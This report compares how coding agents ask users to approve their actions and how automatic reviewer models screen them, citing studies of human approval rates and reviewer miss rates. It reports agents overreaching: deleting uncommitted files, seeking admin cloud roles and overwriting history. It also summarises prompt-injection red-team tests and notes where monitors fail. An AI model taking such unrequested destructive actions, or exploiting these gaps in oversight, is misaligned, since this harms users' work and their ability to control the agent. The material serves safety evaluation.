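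Claude Code and OpenCode both finish without a prompt, but only the OpenCode user loses the folder. Anthropic's policy for Claude Code's reviewer blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Claude Code also runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and shows the reviewer whether there is any. The reviewer could still make a mistake. If the user had asked the agent to delete `exports` by name, the reviewer would probably have allowed it, because the policy accepts an approval that names both the action and what makes it dangerous.

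Small changes to the task alter these counts. If the agent commits and pushes in separate commands, Codex asks three times instead of two, because a commit also needs approval. A test suite that contacts an online service would add another prompt. If the agent chooses a package that the project doesn't list, Claude Code's policy no longer explicitly allows the installation, so the reviewer has to judge it. At two prompts every six steps, a long task may also need many approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes Codex's default as requiring "frequent human approval".

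Kimi Code asked for approval most often in the terminal, but it approves everything when the task runs from a script. All six steps go ahead, including deleting the folder. Claude Code is the stricter of the two when run from a script. It starts in Manual mode, so the agent can read the repository but the software refuses the other five steps.

### What the survey of 21 systems counted

Wang and colleagues recorded which security mechanisms 21 systems offered as of April 2026, whether or not those mechanisms were on by default. The systems included coding agents, general assistants and frameworks for developers.

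| Category | Systems | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | 16 (76%) | A way to limit which tools, files, network addresses or environments the agent can reach | Codex's sandbox modes |
| Runtime approval | 15 (71%) | A way to pause the agent while a person decides | Claude Code's prompt before a shell command |
| Written policies | 14 (67%) | Rules that a person writes to constrain the agent | A file of instructions for Cursor |

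A product counts if it has just one mechanism. OpenClaw appears in all three categories despite its permissive defaults, and so does LangChain, which leaves approval prompts to the developer. The totals therefore show what a determined user or developer could build, not the share of products that protect a beginner.

The survey counts strong and weak mechanisms in the same category equally. Five of the 14 written policies it analysed work only if the model follows them, so a prompt injection could override them. An approval prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" and one that shows every changed line both count as runtime approval.

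The figure of 14 may also be too high. The survey's detailed table has 14 entries for written policies, but they cover only 11 systems, because Claude Code has three entries and Cursor has two. If the total counts entries rather than products, only 11 of the 21 systems (52%) had a written policy. According to the survey's text, the coding agent Devin also has a policy, but the table leaves it out, so the correct number is uncertain.

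Wang and colleagues classified defaults separately, but they sometimes treated optional settings as defaults. Their "default-open" examples include YOLO mode in Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, and Auto-Run in Cursor, both of which users have to turn on. They also list Copilot CLI as "default-closed" because it asks the user to trust each folder.

Trębacz and colleagues introduced OpenAI's automatic reviewer in April as "a safer default", but in September OpenAI's guide still listed the user as the reviewer in the standard mode. Comparing products only by their available features would therefore miss that a new Codex user would still be answering the prompts.

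The survey is out of date on one important point. It found no product that used "intent anchoring", or checking each action against what the user asked for, and Wang and colleagues used this finding in their argument that people must stay involved. But Claude Code's auto mode was already available as a preview, and its reviewer blocks actions beyond the user's request. This looks very close to intent anchoring, and auto mode is now the default.

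### What researchers propose and products leave out

A single policy for every user can be wrong for many of them. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel company and be too loose for someone who never wants to share those details.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for permission systems that adapt to the individual user, published between 2024 and 2026. Such a system has to learn what the user wants, turn this into a policy, and check the agent's actions against it. If ordinary code does the checking, the enforcement is deterministic, so the same action under the same policy gets the same answer each time. A model doing the checking could change its answer or be misled. The proposals had these features:

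- Twelve kept the user's effort low, for example by accepting policies in everyday language or by predicting them.
- Eleven wrote policies in a formal language or used other formal methods to define them precisely.
- Twelve enforced policies deterministically.
- Six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though two of these allowed it only between sessions.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves the first three. As written, this conflicts with their own lists, which place a system called FORGE in all three groups. FORGE's users write policies in everyday language, a model translates them into formal rules, and code enforces the rules. Michael and Roesner may have thought that FORGE fell short in some way.

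The `exports` folder shows that products lack a way to turn a user's stated policy into a deterministic check. Suppose the policy is "never delete files I haven't committed". In Claude Code, the user can type this into the conversation, and the reviewer will treat it as a reason to block a deletion. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the policy can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule is permanent, but it matches the text of a command and can't check whether git has a copy of the files. A hook could enforce this user's policy deterministically by checking with git before each deletion, but the user would have to write the script. A system like FORGE is meant to produce the check from the user's sentence.

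Michael and Roesner found that deterministic enforcement in the products they tested mainly took the form of prompts, and that automatic reviewers were the usual alternative. This fairly describes the chat and office agents in their walkthrough, but the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI also have rules that software enforces without using a model. These rules do little for new users because the user or an administrator has to write most of them.

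Products may have good reasons to hold back. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a research system whose automatically generated rules covered only 71% of the needed constraints, and an experiment in which a model predicted users' permission decisions with 85% accuracy. Enforcing a policy in code does not correct mistakes in the policy. When Michael and Roesner classified the 21 proposals, 12 were preprints and none had formally verified its enforcement code.

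RTBAS, a research system closer to current products, asks the user only about actions it classifies as risky. According to Wang and colleagues, it stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. No product in their survey had adopted it, although Codex does something similar by asking only at the edge of its sandbox. Deleting the `exports` folder is risky but stays inside the sandbox, so Codex would not ask about it.

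### Where products agree and disagree

The makers increasingly offer the same options. In April, wal.sh compared six terminal agents and found that each had between two and six settings, ranging from cautious to automatic, but only Claude Code had a reviewing model. OpenAI released its own within about two weeks, and Qwen Code, Qoder and OpenClaw now offer one too. Among the products in the first table, though, only Claude Code is documented as having automatic review as the starting setting.

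Products also tend to become more permissive as people use them. Wang and colleagues found that most products let a user widen the agent's access during a session, but none showed the total access the user had added. The defaults in the first table therefore describe a first session better than later ones. A Kimi Code user who approves a kind of action for the whole session will soon see fewer than five prompts for the same task.

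The makers still disagree about what an agent should be able to change without approval. Codex's boundary is the workspace, so every push needs approval. Claude Code's boundary also includes the online repositories that were connected to the project when the session began. Its reviewer treats an ordinary push to one of them as routine, but not a push to a repository that the agent connects during the session. Kimi Code and Qwen Code require the user to approve each change, even inside the project, while OpenCode 2 lets the agent edit files anywhere on the computer.

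The defaults also differ in how they handle mistakes that stay inside the project. Codex, Claude Code and Aider let the agent edit files immediately, which is reasonable if git holds an earlier copy. Kimi Code, Qwen Code and CodeBuddy ask before each edit, which takes the user time but also protects work that was never saved in git.

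## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Kimi Code would ask before deleting the `exports` folder, but most users would probably approve. In the largest experiment on this question, paid testers refused about one in seven dangerous commands. In smaller studies, where harmful requests were much more common, people refused roughly half or more of those requests.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

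Around the launch of auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives almost the same rate, 97.1%, for one week of interactive terminal sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, so users refused about one call in 220.

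Anthropic takes its users' approval rate as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands. The rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous requests. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous. If one person rejects only the five dangerous requests and the other rejects only five harmless ones, both have an approval rate of 99.5%.

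| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% |
| Careless reader | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% |

Two people can have the same approval rate even if one reads carefully and catches every dangerous request while the other reads carelessly and catches none. Both also refuse some harmless requests, perhaps because the agent picked the wrong test to run.

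An approval rate doesn't show how carefully people review requests unless we know how many requests deserved a refusal. When Amazon tested Kiro's automatic reviewer with its own staff, the reviewer allowed roughly 97% of the actions it examined, blocked under 1% and passed about 2% to the user. It examined every request and still approved them at about the same rate as people do. The two samples contain different actions, so the match may be partly luck, but a high approval rate is clearly compatible with real review.

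The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may request fewer things worth refusing. Neither figure covers actions that ran in bypass mode or under a saved rule, so the rate could also have changed because a different mix of users still sees prompts.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't accept everything that appears on the screen. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject one only because they want a change. Developers also seem to check code more closely than actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved some type of action without close review.

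### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's trial avoids the base-rate problem because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

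Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Subtraction gives the other figures in the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
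| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous actions let through, was 86% for the testers and 11% for the reviewer.

The table also shows that requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer model would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked and 5% of those it allowed. The 5% figure is based on only six refusals, but it gives no sign that testers were good at spotting what the model missed.

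Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it accounts for the smaller part of the problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to make each swap, so haste and fatigue are difficult to separate.

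The exact numbers warrant caution because Anthropic commissioned the trial and used it to justify a change to its own product, and its announcement doesn't list the commands. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs.

Earlier research suggests that people ignore warnings more often when little is at stake. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 53% of participants clicked past a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In another study it describes, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Developers protecting their own projects might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

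Two features of the trial, however, probably led people to catch more dangerous commands than they would at work. People are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like a sensible next step.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the trial can't show whether a few careful people would catch nearly all such commands or whether everyone would catch one occasionally. If some people are reliably careful, they could lose protection when a product stops asking for their approval by default. In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic conceded that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

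The published results also leave out false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% also requires the rate of unnecessary blocks, which Anthropic measured separately on other data.

Even with these limits, the trial is good evidence that ordinary manual review misses most dangerous commands. The testers would have had to catch more than six times as many to match the reviewer, and low stakes seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. For the Kimi Code user, the deletion comes on the fourth prompt, when attention is probably near its best, but the early catch rate in the trial was still only about 17%.

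### Most people wrote rules that said "ask"

If people are poor at judging actions one at a time, they might do better by deciding in advance which actions to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport.

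The agent attempted 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages. None of the actions had real effects, and every prompt described the action in everyday language.

Yan compared three designs:

- **Per-action approval:** participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
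- **Automatic review:** a model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
- **Self-written rules:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began. The categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Self-written rules |
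|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Self-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review after adjustment, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

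This is because most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they didn't know what the agent would attempt, but it gave them little protection when the requests arrived.

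Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. A traveller might be glad that the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, and at least 84% of people in every group approved that call. People clearly distinguished it from a public post saying that they were travelling, which far fewer approved: 21% under per-action approval, 30% under automatic review and 48% under self-written rules.

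Comparing participants' approvals with their earlier answers gives stronger evidence of lapses. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about actions similar to those in the prompts. In the self-written rules group, 56 of the later prompts were for overreaching actions that the participant had said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, but the study can't show how many.

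Even a good automatic reviewer can fail to stop dangerous actions if it relies on people to reject them. In the automatic-review group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved nearly half. If the model had blocked actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the task required, including the airport ride. Claude Code's reviewer normally blocks, while Kiro's can either block or ask.

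It is unclear why people who wrote their own rules approved more requests. Participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so more permissive people answered the remaining prompts. This can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the overall blocking rate includes actions that "never" rules stopped. Writing the rules may have made participants feel safer. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups, though they were less protected.

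Yan assigned all later participants to the rules group to enlarge it, which adds another uncertainty. In the original randomised sample, the gap with per-action approval was similar, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample wrote their own rules.

Under per-action approval, Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The actions differ too much for a direct comparison, but differences in the settings may explain some of the gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were overreaching. A tester in Anthropic's trial could approve dozens of routine commands before seeing a dangerous one. The frequency of bad requests plausibly affects how often people refuse them, but neither study varied it.

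### Browser warnings and habituation

Research on older security warnings supports that guess. People respond less to something the more they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues describe this in both behaviour and brain activity in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020). Telling users to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to be enough.

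People do heed some warnings, though. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings during ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Users clicked past 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked past 33% of warnings about insecure connections in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

The warnings that people usually obeyed were nearly always right. Insecure-connection warnings often came from badly configured websites rather than attacks, so people learned from experience that clicking through was safe. The most common connection error in Chrome had the highest click-through rate, at 81.8%, and users made about half of those clicks within 1.7 seconds. For expired security certificates, a rarer error, the rate was 57.4%, and users made about half of the clicks within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret the faster clicks as warning fatigue.

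People have less reason to heed approval prompts than any of these warnings, because the prompts usually appear whether or not anything is wrong. They may be more like the screens that once listed an app's permissions before a phone installed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of Android by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to those screens or understood them.

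People can become habituated to repeated messages quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a 2021 review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Spending less time is sensible when the message is the same each time, but an approval prompt for running a test can look almost identical to one for deleting a database. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can be habituated even to a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar notifications. The planted prompt in Anthropic's trial fits this description, since it had the same layout as the routine prompts before it.

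Technical experience doesn't seem to protect people much. Akhawe and Felt found signs that more skilled users clicked past some warnings more often. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and technical professionals were no better than others at noticing the attack. They noticed it slightly less often in all three warning conditions, but the groups were too small to show that expertise makes people worse at this.

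### Designs that restored attention

Better design has sometimes made people much more likely to heed warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) described a new version of Chrome's insecure-connection warning. It replaced technical language with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. The safe choice became a bright blue button, and the option to continue moved behind a link labelled "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the design, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%.

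People's understanding hardly improved, and most of the benefit seems to have come from steering them towards the safe choice. Agent makers can't simply copy this because refusing an agent's request, unlike leaving a suspicious website, usually isn't good advice. If nearly all requests are harmless, a prompt that pushes people to refuse would mostly stop useful work.

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. Only 8.6% of participants noticed something unusual when the software showed a fixed disclaimer, compared with 20.0% for a reminder that stayed on the screen and 25.0% for an alert that interrupted the task. The alert helped most when checking was easy. The share who noticed rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings made them feel safer.

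People who take longer to decide don't necessarily decide better. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports that warnings in a mobile payment experiment lengthened reaction times, most of all when the risk was moderate. That suggests people were reconsidering, but a person can reconsider a command and still not understand it.

People can miss a dangerous action when the approval prompt shows the command but not what it would do to their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that such prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes only temporary build files in one workspace but deletes the source code in another, so reading the command carefully would not reveal the difference.

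Hossain and colleagues tested whether a prompt could supply the missing information. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, but the file contains the full invoice rows.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four prompt designs. Half of the requests were harmful.

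| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

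Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further. Its adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 points, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each design.

These results show that people can judge requests better when the prompt explains what is at stake. But the volunteers made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful, so the results don't show whether people would keep reading after 50 routine prompts. The best-performing prompt also took about twice as long to answer as the short one. If it appeared before every command, people would probably fall into the same habit of clicking through, so it is better suited to the few actions that could do serious harm.

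## Do automatic reviewers catch more than people do?

Automatic reviewers catch far more of the obviously dangerous commands than people do. In Anthropic's trial, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. Vague requests and commands with hidden effects are much harder for automatic reviewers to judge. In one independent test, auto mode's reviewer missed 70% of the overreach it examined, though the test doesn't show whether people would have done better.

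### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic describes a case from its own staff. Someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the call. According to Anthropic's March 2026 account of the design, a call like this goes through the following steps:

1. Claude Code applies any stored rules and lets routine calls, such as edits inside the project, skip review. Changing a cloud role doesn't qualify.
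2. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations and all tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages.
3. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block, with instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the reviewer goes over the same material again and reasons before it answers. It compares the call with the block rules, then with the exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it.
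5. If the reviewer still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.

In the billing case, the user's message and the tool call were enough to reveal the problem, because the user asked for read-only access and the tool call requested full control.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain prompt injections. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer did worse on a set of real overreach cases. Given only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

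This design limits what the reviewer can check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The reviewer can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text appears in a tool call, but it can't see the text of a script that was already in the project.

A separate check scans tool outputs for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent receives them. To succeed, an attack must get past this check, mislead the agent, and produce a tool call that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never received the hostile text.

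By August, Anthropic had added fixed refusals, which it calls hard denies. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies. But the reviewer still has to recognise that a command would send secrets out, so a hard deny is less reliable than a deny rule that software enforces.

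Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. A scripted session has no person to ask for approval, so under the March design Claude Code ended the session.

### Codex reviews fewer actions with more information

Codex's Auto-review, which users have to turn on, covers a much smaller share of the agent's work. It reviews only requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as requests to run a command outside the sandbox, connect to a blocked address or open a new website.

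| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands inside the project | Reviewed, unless read-only or covered by an allow rule | Not reviewed |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs |
| Can the reviewer investigate? | Claude Code supplies some facts, such as git status | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
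| Repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the current turn |
| Can the user overrule a block? | Often, by naming the action clearly, but not for hard denies | The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer can refuse again |

Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use to illustrate how the sandbox and Auto-review divide the work. Of these, 9,280 run inside the sandbox without review, and the other 720 go to Auto-review, which approves 713. In four of the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stops and asks the user. Auto-review saves a person from answering about 720 prompts, but it cannot stop a harmful action among the 9,280, such as deleting the uncommitted `exports` folder.

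Unlike auto mode's reviewer, Auto-review receives tool outputs, so it can check that a job number came from a real search. This also means that hostile text in a web page may reach Auto-review as well as the agent. Neither reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning.

OpenAI tested Auto-review before releasing it in April. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests people would approve, but people also approve dangerous requests, so agreeing with them doesn't prove good judgement. To test safety, OpenAI used partly synthetic cases because real traffic contains few dangerous ones. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overreach cases and 99.3% of the prompt injection cases.

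The second figure covers attacks that run an intruder's code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. That judgment may be right, but it means the score depends partly on what OpenAI counts as harm.

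### Why Anthropic's second stage misses more

Anthropic's March account measured both stages of its reviewer on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

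The second stage runs only on calls that the first stage has flagged, so it can cancel a block but never add one. This cuts false alarms from about one in 12 to one in 250, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate therefore results both from a choice about how often to interrupt the agent and from limits on what the model can recognise.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

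The 17% figure also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. It also can't show whether the reviewer catches more than people do, because it includes actions on the basis that a person caught them.

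### Apollo Research's attacks

Anthropic later gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, including whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. Anthropic made some of these changes after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, showed Anthropic one set of attacks that had succeeded, and kept another set hidden for a second test.

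According to Anthropic, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the hidden set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would now be just under 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

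Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. It also didn't give an updated false-alarm rate in its announcement, so part of the improvement may come from blocking more calls overall. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at the March false-alarm rate, a session with 25 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

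Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists design problems that the pilot raised but did not settle. One is whether a reviewer should block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Early blocking stops work that may never cause harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. Auto mode mostly waits, since edits inside the project skip review. Another problem is what counts as the user's authorisation when a task runs for days, which is also where Anthropic's reviewer most often went wrong.

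### Manual and automatic sessions in real use

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in customers' sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 on the ten-point severity scale meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database.

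Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm at level 7 or above, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users chose their own mode and the comparison wasn't randomised. The people who turned it on may have had different skills, projects or habits from those who stayed in Manual. They may have saved it for low-risk work, which would make it look safer than it is, or used it for long and difficult tasks, which would make it look less safe.

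The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which caused severe harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each group, so readers can't rule this out.

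Saved rules also complicate the comparison. In a manual session, a broad allow rule can let commands run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore come from actions that no person reviewed. The result is still useful as a description of how people use Manual mode, but it can't show how much harm a given user would avoid by switching to auto mode.

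### Prompt injection tests

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026 against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

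| Model and product | With automatic review | Without approval prompts or review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The most widely quoted result is that no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode. The model's own resistance explains most of this result. Claude resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, and the 0.09% average would amount to about two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three models.

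In Trajectory Labs' tests of Codex, successful attacks fell from about 137 in 720 with full access to 42 with Auto-review. Some of that reduction probably came from the sandbox rather than the reviewer, because Auto-review works inside a sandbox and full access has none.

The test doesn't cleanly rank the two reviewers, because they protected different models. The browser set-up may also have affected Codex's result. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the same browser tools and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Auto-review checks a connected tool only if that tool's labels or settings call for approval, so it may not have checked every browser action.

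Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out, so the Codex figure was already out of date. Zero successes across 72 scenarios is also still compatible with an attack succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. Making ten attempts at each scenario doesn't narrow that range much, because they aren't ten independent tests. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the result, but wanted more independent confirmation.

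Researchers soon found attacks that succeeded. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports one that led both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review to run an attacker's code while they were checking third-party software for security problems. The attack worked on Claude Sonnet 5, which had a perfect record in the Trajectory Labs test.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes another attack, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the attempt. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed hostile instructions. A user would still expect auto mode to prevent it.

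### Vague requests

The vendors' tests mostly use actions that are clearly wrong once someone looks at them. Everyday requests are often more ambiguous, and when Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was unclear.

Ji, Li and colleagues tested this soon after the launch in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 prompts that made the goal clear but left the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk unclear. The prompts covered four kinds of software operations work, such as cleaning up old build files. Claude Code made 253 calls that changed something, and the researchers compared the reviewer's decision on each with what they had determined in advance the user had authorised.

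The table sets their results beside the companies' own. The tests use different cases, so the rows don't rank the products.

| Test | Reviewer | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Auto mode | Real overreach by staff members' agents | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | Auto mode | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Auto-review | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% |
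| Ji and colleagues, April | Auto mode | Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Auto mode | Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% |

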